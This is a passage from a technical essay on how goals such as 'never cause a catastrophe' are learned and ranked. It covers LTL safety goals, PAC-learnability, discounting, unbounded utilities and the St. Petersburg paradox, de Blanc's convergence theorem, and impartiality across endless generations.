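| The agent returns to its base infinitely often | G F b | recurrence | no | no |
| The agent reaches the target within H steps | g ∨ X g ∨ X X g ∨ … (H terms) | finitary | yes | yes |

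Any violation of a safety formula can be detected from a finite prefix of the history. For a utility that is 1 when the formula holds and 0 otherwise, this is equivalent to upper semicontinuity. Lower semicontinuity corresponds to guarantee formulas, whose satisfaction can always be detected from a finite prefix. For a finitary formula, there is a fixed H such that the first H steps always determine whether the formula holds. Setting ε to one half in the definition of continuity gives the same condition, so the continuous LTL goals are exactly the finitary ones.

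An LTL goal can have a best policy without being upper semicontinuous. In an environment with finitely many states, every LTL formula has an optimal policy with finite memory (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023, *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*). Upper semicontinuity matters when the environment has infinitely many states. For example, an agent might have a single attempt at reaching a target, with probability 1 − 1/t of success at step t. This environment has infinitely many states because it must keep count of t. As with the growing prize, waiting longer is always better but waiting for ever is worthless, so F g has no best policy. The goal G ¬c, by contrast, has a best policy in every environment.

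### A leak too slow to notice

An agent also has to find the best policy, and the data may not help it do so for this goal. For example, a safe state might have two actions. Action a keeps the agent there for certain, while action b leads to a permanent catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁶ each time the agent takes it.

If the agent tests b for 10,000 steps, it sees the catastrophe with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, which is about 1%. In the other 99% of runs, b looks as safe as a. But the probability of surviving n steps of b is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows, so an agent that uses b for ever meets the catastrophe with probability 1. Using a for ever therefore has utility 1 and using b for ever has utility 0, the largest difference possible.

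A longer test would help. The agent has a 95% chance of seeing the leak within about 3 million steps. But if the leak has probability 10⁻⁹, the agent needs about 3 billion steps for the same chance, and it does not know in advance which leaks to look for.

### No fixed amount of data is enough

Yang and colleagues formalize this with the standard model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*. The environment has finitely many states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The learner is given the states, the actions and the goal, but not the probabilities. It tries actions, observes the resulting states, and can return to the start at any time. After N steps it outputs a policy.

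A goal is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if, for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, the learner can choose in advance an N large enough that its policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the environment. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which rules out "never", "eventually" and "infinitely often" goals. Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety and reachability goals in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

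The proof uses two environments. Each has a waiting state, a good state and a bad state, and the agent can never leave the good or the bad state. In environment 1, action a leads from the waiting state to the good state with probability p per step, and action b leads to the bad state with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in the waiting state. Environment 2 swaps the effects of the two actions. The goal is never to enter the bad state.

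1. Any policy leaves the waiting state eventually, with probability 1. Whichever action it is taking when it leaves is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so its success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1.
2. The best policy in each environment succeeds with probability 1. For ε below one half, no policy is therefore within ε of the best in both.
3. With probability at least (1 − p)^N, the learner sees no exit from the waiting state in N steps. Its data then look the same in both environments, so in at least one of them it outputs a bad policy with probability at least one half.
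4. The probability of failure in that environment is at least (1 − p)^N/2. Keeping it below δ requires N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 1.6 million samples. As p goes to 0, the bound goes to infinity, so no N works for every p.

The same argument covers every LTL goal without a deadline. Yang and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a history step by step and has finitely many internal states. If the formula is not finitary, the automaton has a loop of one of two kinds. Repeating the first kind for ever satisfies the formula, but after any number of rounds a detour can still lead to permanent failure. The second kind is the same with success and failure exchanged. For G ¬c, the loop is one uneventful step and the detour is the catastrophe. They then build two environments in which the agent goes round the loop while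 it waits, and one exit continues the loop for ever while the other starts the detour. The utility is discontinuous at the history that repeats the loop for ever, so for LTL goals each discontinuity yields a pair of environments that no fixed amount of data can reliably tell apart.

They also ran existing algorithms on a three-state environment of this kind, where the goal was to reach the good state and p was between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples an algorithm needed to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

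The model makes the learner's task easier by letting the agent start again after a catastrophe, but harder by requiring success in every environment, including ones that the agent has good reason to think unlikely. If the agent has a prior probability for each environment, upper semicontinuity still gives it a best policy. Suppose it thinks that either a or b leaks, with equal probability, that the other action is perfectly safe, and that it gets no second chance. Its best policy is to pick an action and stick to it, which avoids the catastrophe with probability one half. Switching after m steps would only add the risk that the first choice had already leaked. But nothing the agent observes before a catastrophe can give it a reason to change its mind.

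### Why continuous goals are learnable

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that every continuous utility is PAC-learnable, including those with more than two values. Their proof reduces the problem to one with a deadline:

1. Choose H so that nothing after step H changes U by more than ε/3.
2. Replace U by a utility that depends only on the first H steps. For each prefix of length H, pick one continuation, say the one that repeats a fixed state and action for ever, and use its value for all the others.
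3. Treat each prefix as a state of a larger environment, and pay the whole utility as a reward at step H. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a finite horizon, for which PAC algorithms exist.
4. Run such an algorithm until its policy is within ε/3 of the best for the new utility. The replacement changes the value of any policy by at most ε/3, so the policy is within ε of the best for U.

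The 2021 proof for finitary formulas is the special case in which the first H steps settle U exactly.

Slow leaks do little harm here. A leak with probability p per step occurs within H steps with probability at most Hp. If H is 10,000 and p is 10⁻⁶, ignoring the leak lowers the expected value of U by at most 1% of its range. A learner can therefore overlook any leak too slow for it to detect.

The theorem bounds the number of samples, but the bound may be too large to be useful in practice. With two states and two actions there are 4^100, or about 10^60, sequences of 100 state-action pairs, and the construction treats each sequence as a separate state. Yang and colleagues also prove that if a program can compute the utility to any accuracy, a program can do the learning too, since a computable utility is always continuous.

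Continuity is sufficient for learning but not necessary. The 2023 paper gives a counterexample in which the single sequence abaabaaab…, whose runs of a's keep getting longer, has utility 0 and every other sequence has utility 1. This utility function is discontinuous at that sequence. But in an environment with finitely many states, a policy that looks only at the current state has probability zero of producing the sequence, because the pattern requires unlimited memory. Every such policy is therefore optimal, and the learner can output one without taking any samples. The example is contrived, and Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that resembles it. LTL goals include no such exceptions, because their discontinuities always lie on histories that a finite environment can produce.

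### Discounted substitutes

Many practical algorithms take a formula such as G ¬c but optimise a different objective. In 2020, Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a method in which an automaton tracks the history and gives a reward whenever it is in an accepting state, with later rewards counting for less. Littman and colleagues proposed *geometric LTL* in 2017, in which each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step, so "always" means "until the operator expires". Alur and colleagues study *discounted LTL*, which keeps the syntax of LTL and discounts its operators.

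For the goal of avoiding a catastrophe, all three methods give the same utility under suitable settings. A history is worth 1 if the catastrophe never happens and 1 − λⁿ if it first happens after n safe steps, where λ is a discount factor slightly below 1. This is the original goal for a world that stops with probability 1 − λ at every step, where nothing counts after the world stops. The utility is continuous and therefore PAC-learnable. If λ is 0.999, two histories that agree for the first 4,603 steps differ in value by at most 0.01.

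It is learnable because the slow leak now barely matters. With λ = 0.999, using the leaky action for ever is worth about 0.999, and perfect safety is worth 1. An agent that aims to be within 0.01 of the best may choose either. Alur and colleagues present this insensitivity as an advantage, since small errors about the environment no longer have drastic effects. That is an advantage if the designer cares mainly about the first few thousand steps, but if the designer wanted the catastrophe never to happen, the guarantee covers a different goal.

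The discounted substitute can also reverse a preference. Suppose the agent can either take a gamble with a 50% chance of immediate catastrophe and a 50% chance of permanent safety, or use the leaky action for ever. Under the original goal, the gamble is worth 0.5 and the leaky action 0. Under the discounted goal with λ = 0.999, the gamble is still worth about 0.5, but the leaky action is worth 0.999. The discounted goal ranks the two correctly only when 1 − λ is smaller than about 10⁻⁶, the probability of the leak. Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues showed that for each environment some setting of their parameters produces an optimal policy for the formula. But as Yang and colleagues note, the right setting depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

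No other choice of discounted rewards avoids this. Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved that for reaching a target, no discounted reward scheme has the right optimal policies for all transition probabilities, even if the rewards depend on the whole history so far. The same proof works for safety with small changes. A scheme that prefers immediate success to immediate failure must do so by some margin, and the first few thousand steps determine nearly all of the discounted sum. We can therefore choose transition probabilities that make a bad policy look good for that long.

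Long-run average reward does better here. If the agent earns 1 per step before the catastrophe and 0 per step afterwards, its expected average equals the probability that the catastrophe never happens. For "infinitely often" goals, Alur, Bansal and colleagues left open whether an average reward could always preserve the optimal policies. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives a translation for all LTL goals. Because the translation preserves the goal, learning it remains as hard as before.

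Discounting can also make an agent give up safety for another goal at a predictable time. Suppose the agent should always stay in a safe zone and eventually reach a target outside it. No history satisfies both requirements, so in ordinary LTL every policy has value 0. In discounted LTL, the value of a conjunction is the smaller of the values of its two parts. If the agent leaves the zone and reaches the target at step n, staying safe has value 1 − λⁿ and reaching the target has value λⁿ. The smaller value is largest when both are about one half. With λ = 0.99, the agent therefore stays safe for 69 steps and then leaves, which a designer who meant "always" as an absolute limit would not expect.

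A fixed deadline is simpler than discounting but can make different goals equivalent. On a finite sequence, "infinitely often p" and "eventually p for ever" both mean only that p is true at the last step.

### Learning with extra knowledge

The original goal is learnable if the agent knows enough about the environment beforehand. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give an algorithm that takes the *ε-recurrence time* T as an input. T is roughly how many steps the agent must watch to learn which states will recur for ever. More exactly, under every policy that depends only on the current state, a run of T steps must, with probability at least 1 − ε, enter a set of states that the system never leaves and keeps moving around in, and visit each state in that set twice.

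The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried an action often enough, it assumes that the action leads straight to permanent success, so it keeps exploring. After that, it uses the observed frequencies to estimate where the action leads. It stops when its best policy relies only on actions it has tried often enough. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

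If the leak has probability 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, T is about 2.3 million steps. An agent that does not know T can calculate an upper bound from the smallest positive transition probability, but the general formula of Perez and colleagues gives a bound of about 12 trillion steps for this two-state example.

This solution is better suited to a robot in a simulator than to a civilisation. It depends on the smallest relevant probability, which nobody knows for an unprecedented catastrophe. The algorithm's optimism about untried actions would also be dangerous where a single mistake cannot be undone. An agent could instead report the best guarantee its data support, but in the worst case that guarantee is trivial.

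### Is a late end almost as good as none?

A designer could drop the requirement that the catastrophe never happen and choose a continuous utility U from the start. Whether that is acceptable depends on the designer's values, because under a continuous U the end of civilisation barely lowers U if it comes late enough. A participant in the discussion under the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* was inclined to want continuity but raised this as a doubt, asking whether there is any length of time such that a wonderful civilisation that lasts that long and then dies is almost as good as one that exists indefinitely. Anyone who answers no has a discontinuous utility.

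For example, suppose a civilisation that lasts T years is worth 1 − exp(−T/τ), where τ is a constant number of years, and one that never ends is worth 1. This utility is continuous. If τ is a billion years, lasting 10 billion years is worth 0.99995. The agent would therefore choose certain extinction after 10 billion years over a 99.99% chance of an endless civilisation with a 0.01% chance of immediate extinction, which is worth 0.9999. With a larger τ, the agent would still make this kind of choice, but with a later extinction date.

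Vanessa Kosoy's 2015 post *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, which proposed upper semicontinuity as a remedy for the procrastination paradox, partly defends discounting. Kosoy considers an agent that cares about all possible universes, each encoded as an infinite sequence of bits, and gives more weight to those that a short program can generate. The distant future of one sequence is also the beginning of another, because some program generates that later part on its own. The agent therefore cares about late events more than its stated discount suggests. The weight of events at time t falls roughly as 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs t. A discount that halves every year gives year one million a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), but a program needs only some tens of bits to specify that year.

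A commenter on the post doubted that this is the right way to care about the future. Why should a year with a short description matter more than its neighbours in a universe with infinite time? The defence also leaves the original difficulty in place, because if the weights have a finite sum, then for any ε > 0, everything after a late enough date still counts for less than ε.

Upper semicontinuity allows a more direct answer. Another commenter doubted that a bounded utility could describe a person in a universe where they lived for ever. Kosoy replied that a bounded utility can include a finite bonus for endless life. In the example, T years of life are worth 1 − exp(−T/τ), and endless life is worth 2. The value of a finite life approaches 1 as T grows, and the utility jumps to 2 at the limit, so it is upper but not lower semicontinuous. The commenter called the idea "sneaky" but still had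 doubts, and wondered whether to give up numerical utilities altogether.

With the bonus, a 51% chance of endless life, with immediate death otherwise, is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, while every certain finite life is worth less than 1. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to a certain life of a trillion years, or of any other finite length. Many people would find it reckless to accept a 49% chance of dying at once. With the continuous version, the agent turns down a gamble on endless life that carries even a tiny risk of immediate death, once the certain life is long enough. That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks it matters that life never ends.

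More generally, let endless life be worth 1 + b. The agent then prefers a chance q of endless life to every certain finite life exactly when q is at least 1/(1 + b). This threshold is 50% in Kosoy's example, where b = 1, about 99% when b = 0.01, and 1% when b = 99. Continuity requires b = 0, while upper semicontinuity allows any b ≥ 0, so the people whose values the agent serves can choose b. Upper semicontinuity excludes only a negative b, the view that endless life is worse than a sufficiently long finite one. Someone with that view who could choose the length of their life would have no best choice, like the agent with the growing prize.

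The bonus makes the goal harder to learn. A learner can ignore it, find a policy within ε of the best for the continuous part, and be sure of losing at most b + ε overall. The two-environment argument shows that the learner cannot guarantee a much smaller loss. If the leak is slow enough, choosing the wrong action loses almost no value over finite years but loses the whole bonus b for endless life. A small b therefore limits the loss from an undetected leak, but it also means that the agent will risk little for an endless future.

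## Stakes that grow without limit

In the last example, no civilisation could be worth more than 1 + b, however long it lasted. Many people would reject this ceiling because they value the thousandth good century as much as the first. But without a ceiling, the expected utilities that an agent uses to rank its policies may be infinite or may not exist.

### A St. Petersburg game played over time

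Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at every step and the agent observes the results. A history is worth 2^t if the first head comes at step t, and 0 if no head ever comes. The first head comes at step t with probability 2^(−t), so each step adds exactly 1 to the expected utility:

E[U] = ½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

This is the *St. Petersburg game*, a problem from the early eighteenth century. Every possible payoff is finite, and with probability 3/4 the player receives only 2 or 4.

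Infinite expected values are of little use for comparing gambles. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, recall the Petrograd gamble, which pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game whatever happens. It is surely better, but both have infinite expected value, and so does a one-in-a-million chance to play the St. Petersburg game.

Losses make the problem worse. Suppose the agent gains 2^t if the first head comes at an odd step t and loses 2^t if it comes at an even one. The expected utility is then 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. This sum is 0 if we add the terms in pairs from the start, 1 if we set the first term aside and pair the rest, and infinite if we take two gains for every loss. The expected utility is therefore undefined, so the agent cannot compare this gamble with anything.

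Unbounded utility can also distort conclusions about a population of agents. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI programs that design their successors, with fitter programs spreading. If average utility is a bounded, continuous function of fitness, the population's expected utility converges to the average utility at the highest fitness as the population converges to that fitness. Without a bound, a small chance of a catastrophic program could drive expected utility to minus infinity.

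### Every computable environment at once

An agent in an unknown environment needs a prior probability for each environment it might be in. One ambitious choice, which the theoretical agent AIXI uses, gives some weight to every environment that a program can simulate. For priors of this kind, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that unbounded utilities have no finite expected value. His theorem makes these assumptions:

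- **Interaction.** Actions and perceptions are whole numbers, from finite or infinite sets. An environment is a function that determines each perception from the agent's actions so far.
- **Prior.** Every computable environment has positive probability. There is also a computable function that gives, for the code of each such environment, a positive lower bound on its probability. For example, the bound for the i-th program in a list might be 2^(−i).
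- **Utility.** U depends only on the infinite sequence of perceptions, and it is *computably unbounded* from above. This means that some program reads prefixes and, whenever it halts, outputs a number that U is sure to reach or exceed on every continuation. Among the prefixes that are consistent with the agent's perceptions so far, these numbers have no upper limit.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is +∞ or undefined. If U is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is −∞ or undefined. If U is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined.

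U does not have to be computable. In the coin game, it is enough that a program can wait for the first head and then output 2^t. This matters when the set of perceptions is finite, because every computable utility is then continuous and therefore bounded. In that case, the theorem concerns only discontinuous utilities such as this one. With infinitely many perceptions, a computable utility can be unbounded. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves that a computable utility has convergent expected values if and only if it is bounded.

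The proof uses the fact that a short program can produce an enormous number.

1. List all programs that might output a number, and let B(n) be the largest output among the first n programs that halt. B grows so fast that for every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n.
2. Turn the program that outputs B(n) into an environment. This environment repeats the perceptions that the agent has already had, runs the program to obtain B(n), and searches for a continuation that guarantees a utility of at least B(n). It then produces that continuation, whatever the agent does.
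3. A program can carry out this conversion, so there is a computable function f such that the environment has a prior probability of at least 1/f(n). The agent's data do not lower this probability, because the environment predicted them with certainty.
4. For infinitely many n, B(n) is at least f(n), so the environment contributes at least f(n) · 1/f(n) = 1 to the expected utility. A series with infinitely many terms of at least 1 does not converge.

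Even a utility that grows very slowly is affected. Suppose a first head at step t is worth only the number of digits in t, and a program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ). If a 200-bit program describes an environment where the first head comes at step 10^(10^100), that environment has a probability of about 10^(−60) and a utility of about 10^100, so it alone adds about 10^40 to the expected utility. Each extra bit halves the probability, but the highest utility available from a program of a given length grows faster than every computable function of that length.

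The environments in the proof ignore the agent's actions, so their contributions might cancel when the agent compares two policies. We can prevent this by changing the construction so that an environment delivers the high utility if the agent's next action is a, and a fixed low utility otherwise. We can do the same for action b. If one policy chooses a and the other b, the difference between their expected utilities contains infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1.

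The theorem also shows a limit of upper semicontinuity. An upper semicontinuous U is always bounded above, but if it is computably unbounded from below, every policy has an expected utility of −∞ under such a prior. All policies are then optimal, so the earlier guarantee that a best policy exists doesn't help the agent choose one.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this problem. The utility could depend on something other than perceptions, and whether its expected value is finite would then depend on the details. The utility could be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it, then utility is unbounded but has a finite expected value. The agent could also consider fewer environments. Finally, the utility could be bounded, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest option.

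### What unbounded preferences violate

These results concern a particular way of calculating expected value, so a defender of unbounded utility could blame the calculation. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes and allows unbounded utilities, so the theorem does not settle whether the defender would be right.

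Paul Christiano's 2022 post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function, or even that preferences are complete or transitive. It makes three assumptions about preferences over gambles:

- **Antisymmetry.** If A is better than B, then B is not better than A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There are a baseline outcome Z and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, … such that a coin toss between Z and X₁ is better than Z, and a coin toss between Z and each later X is better than the previous X for certain.
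- **Dominance.** Replacing every part of a mixture with something better makes the whole mixture better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Consider the gamble G = ½Z + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …. Replace Z with a coin toss between Z and X₁, X₁ with a coin toss between Z and X₂, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new gamble is better than G. But the new gamble yields X₁ with probability ½ · ½ = ¼, X₂ with probability ¼ · ½ = ⅛, and so on, with the remaining ½ on Z. This is G again, so G is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

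If both gains and losses are unbounded, even a weaker form of dominance fails. Suppose a gamble has payoffs 1, −3, 9, −27, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …. The first two terms of its expected value add up to ½ − ¾ = −¼, and each later pair also has a negative sum. The gamble is therefore a mixture of gambles that are each worse than nothing. But if we leave the payoff of 1 on its own and pair the remaining terms, the first pair adds up to −¾ + 9/8 = 3/8, and each later pair also has a positive sum. The same gamble is then a mixture of gambles that are each better than nothing. An agent with such preferences has to deny that a mixture of good gambles must be good, or that a mixture of bad gambles must be bad.

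*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) defends a similar principle, *Countable Independence*. If each part of one mixture is at least as good as the corresponding part of another, then the first mixture is at least as good as the second, and it is better if any part with positive probability is better. For finite mixtures, this is the ordinary Independence axiom.

The St. Petersburg game violates Countable Independence because the game is better than any finite payoff, and each of its outcomes is a finite payoff. We can describe the game as a mixture of its outcomes or as a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. Each copy is better than the corresponding outcome, so the principle implies that the game is better than itself.

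Russell and Isaacs illustrate the practical problem with Lin, who values money linearly and owns ticket A for a St. Petersburg game. Someone offers her $100 plus ticket B, for a separate St. Petersburg game, in exchange for A. The trip to make the exchange costs $50, which seems worth paying. On arrival she learns that B will pay only $16. She values A above any finite sum, so she keeps it and has spent $50 for nothing. She would have done the same whatever B turned out to pay, so staying at home was certain to be better. Lin avoids this loss if she foresees her own choices. But in a variant where the other person would first tell her how A turned out, she pays $50 to avoid the meeting.

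Arntzenius and colleagues, discussing Satan's apple, hold that a rational agent facing an infinite problem may end up with a worse result than it could have had. Russell and Isaacs reply that in some infinite puzzles every strategy is worse than some other strategy, so choosing one is hardly a fault. Lin, however, had a strategy that no other strategy was sure to beat. One could still excuse her because she cannot control her later self. But the same excuse would apply to agents who violate the ordinary Independence axiom, so one of the main arguments for expected utility theory would fail too.

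The reply matters because the objection can be raised against an older argument for bounded utility. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines Vann McGee's proof that an agent with unbounded utility and reasonable beliefs can be led to accept bets that together are certain to lose. Russell and Isaacs count McGee's puzzle among those in which every strategy is worse than some other strategy.

Countable Independence requires slightly less than a bounded utility. Y counts as at least twice as good as X if a coin toss between Y and a fixed baseline is at least as good as X. Russell and Isaacs call preferences *limited* if there is no endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. For complete and transitive rankings, Countable Independence is equivalent to limitedness together with ordinary Independence.

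*Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) proves that such rankings may assign each outcome a list of bounded numbers. The agent compares two gambles by the expected value of the first number, uses the next number to break a tie, and so on. An agent may therefore give today's happiness lexical priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever. But it may not give each day's happiness priority over that of all earlier days, because the stakes would then grow without limit. If the ranking also satisfies the Archimedean axiom, a single bounded number for each outcome is enough.

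### Where to put the ceiling

Choosing a bound is difficult. In Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below 10^(−21), so the person will almost certainly die that night.

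Any transitive ranking must be timid or reckless. Under a *timid* ranking, a tiny decrease in a payoff's probability sometimes outweighs an arbitrarily large increase in its size. Under a *reckless* ranking, any certain payoff, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large finite one. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when the utility of finite payoffs has no upper bound.

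Suppose that utility equals the number of years lived, up to a cap of 10^100 years. The agent then accepts 100 trades and stops, with a 90% chance of living for 10^100 years. This seemingly sensible behaviour depends on the cap. With a cap of 10^10,000 years, the agent stops after 10,000 trades and has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving the night. Even with the lower cap, it would give up a certain 10^50 years for one chance in 10^49 of living 10^100 years. A bound guarantees that expected utility exists, but a high bound leaves most of the reckless behaviour in place.

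A low bound makes the agent refuse enormous gains. Suppose T years of happy life are worth 1 − exp(−T/τ), as in the previous section, with τ equal to 100 million years. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. Gamble A gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Gamble B gives 10^80 happy years on heads and one extra second of misery on tails. The extra years in B are worth about 4 × 10^(−44). If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happy life is good, the extra second lowers the value of tails by about 3 × 10^(−16). The agent therefore chooses A, giving up an even chance of nearly 10^80 more happy years to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

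Near a lower bound, the agent takes extreme risks instead. If suffering counts in the same way but negatively, an agent facing 10^10 years of it prefers a gamble with a 1 in 10^43 chance of escaping it and 10^80 years of suffering otherwise. The value of 10^10 years of suffering is already so close to the lower bound that the additional years hardly count.

A bound can also make present choices depend on events that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good. If the historians are right, the world is already near the bound, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. The best choice may therefore be an option that helps only a few people, and only if a conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. Hayden Wilkinson, who defended recklessness in 2022 under the name *fanaticism*, also objects to this dependence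 on distant events.

A discounted sum is bounded but avoids the problem, because past rewards add a constant and do not change the value of a benefit today. It does this by giving less weight to later years. McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, finds it implausible that rationality should require there to be a date so late that we would trade a thousand years of utter happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today.

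### Keeping utility unbounded

A comment quoted under Christiano's post objects that "The utility function is not up for grabs." If people value each additional life equally, an agent that caps utility no longer acts on their values. Russell and Isaacs take this objection seriously. They see nothing wrong with a Methuselah who, for any probability p above zero, would trade a guaranteed dollar for a chance p of living some large enough number of extra years. They are unsure whether to accept their own principle.

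One defence keeps unbounded utility and restricts the gambles. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, extends the classical representation theorems with a truncation-continuity condition. Roughly, a strict preference must survive cutting off a gamble's most extreme payoffs, if the cutoff is far enough out. His theory allows unbounded utility for the normal distribution and any other distribution with a finite average. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* revises Leonard Savage's axioms to permit acts and outcomes of unbounded utility. A commenter on Christiano's post adds that such a restricted set of beliefs can remain closed under finite mixtures and under learning from events of positive probability.

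When utility is unbounded, an infinite mixture of gambles can have infinite expected utility even if each gamble's expected utility is finite, and ordinary ignorance can produce such a mixture. Suppose a machine fails with probability δ at each step, and utility is the number of steps it survives. For any known δ above zero, the expected utility is finite. But if the agent considers all values of δ between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1). The expected number of steps is then ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which is infinite. Watching the machine survive does not make the expectation finite, since that only makes small values of δ more likely.

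Another proposal is a *leverage penalty*, which makes a hypothesis less probable the more utility is at stake. This could restore finite expected values, but the agent's beliefs would then depend on what it cares about. Christiano objects that if one decision could affect a vast number of people, there could also be a vast number of people making ordinary, correlated decisions, so the stakes would be just as large. He thinks his own uncertainty about the number of happy people already resembles a St. Petersburg game.

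Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, instead looks for a decision theory that can accommodate such preferences. Any such theory has to give up Countable Independence. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane identify a further difficulty for these theories in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. Let S be the payoff of a St. Petersburg game, and toss a separate coin. Gamble A pays 2 on heads and 2S on tails, while gamble B pays 2S on heads and 2 on tails. Both offer every prize with the same probability as S. Yet A and B together always pay 2S + 2, which is 2 more than twice S. If the values of these exchanges add up, exchanging S for A and S for B cannot both be worth nothing. The agent must therefore distinguish between gambles with identical probabilities, which a ranking based only on the probabilities of histories cannot do.

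A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some very long finite life to any shorter life for certain. If it also thinks endless life is better than every finite life, it must prefer any chance of endless life, however small, to any finite life. This preference, which Beckstead and Thomas call *infinity obsession*, violates the Archimedean axiom. A real-valued U rules it out, but only by assigning endless life a fixed value that sufficiently long finite lives exceed. A single real-valued utility therefore cannot represent both valuing every year equally and valuing endless life above all finite lives.

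### A bound does not prevent deferral

The growing prize is bounded, and the agent still defers for ever. Bounding an unbounded prize does not help either. Suppose that a first press at step t is worth t, and never pressing is worth 0. This utility is unbounded, and waiting another step always raises the prize. Replacing t with t/(t + 1) bounds the utility, but t/(t + 1) equals 1 − 1/(t + 1), which is the growing prize moved forward by one step.

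The same compression works for any utility that is at least 0. Replacing U with U/(U + 1) gives a bounded utility that ranks all histories in the same order. The change affects how the agent trades off probabilities, but when waiting carries no risk, only the order matters. The devil's trades do carry risk, because each one lowers the probability of surviving the night. If they carried none, an agent whose utility approached its upper bound without reaching it would keep trading forever and never use a ticket.

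Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example of an action that is always better to take one step later, and require a form of continuity so that their agent has an optimal policy. When the sets of actions and observations are finite, continuity also bounds the gains and losses. A designer who finds continuity too restrictive could require only upper semicontinuity, which prevents the deferral and limits the gains. The designer would still have to limit the losses, or check that the agent's beliefs keep the expected loss finite.

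## Treating all times equally in an endless future

Valuing the thousandth good century as much as the first is one case of a more general view, that people's welfare matters equally whenever they live. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held this view, and many economists share it. It conflicts with continuity, and in an endless future it is hard to turn into any ranking.

A *stream* (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) lists the welfare of every generation. If each observation reports the welfare of one generation, every history determines a stream, so a utility function on streams is also one on histories. An impartial person might make two demands:

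- **Finite anonymity.** Swapping the welfare levels of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse. The same then holds for any finite number of swaps.
- **Strong Pareto.** A change that helps at least one generation and harms none is an improvement.

When the number of generations is finite, ranking streams by total welfare satisfies both.

### Each half of continuity contradicts the two demands

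Suppose that a utility function U satisfies both demands and that welfare can be 0 or 1.

By finite anonymity, the streams (1, 0, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 0, …) and so on all have the same utility, u. As the 1 moves later, the streams converge in the prefix topology to (0, 0, 0, …). If U were upper semicontinuous, this limit would have a utility of at least u. But by strong Pareto it is worse than (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so its utility is below u. U is therefore not upper semicontinuous.

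The histories (0, 1, 1, 1, …), (1, 0, 1, 1, …), (1, 1, 0, 1, …) and so on, in which the single 0 comes ever later, also share one utility, v. They converge to (1, 1, 1, …). Lower semicontinuity requires this limit to have a utility of at most v, but strong Pareto requires its utility to be greater than v. U is therefore not lower semicontinuous either.

The streams with a single 1 are ranked like the outcomes in the button problem, where one success is equally good whenever it comes and never succeeding is worse. An agent that can help exactly one generation, and can always wait to help a later one, has the same reason to postpone.

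### A distance that ignores dates

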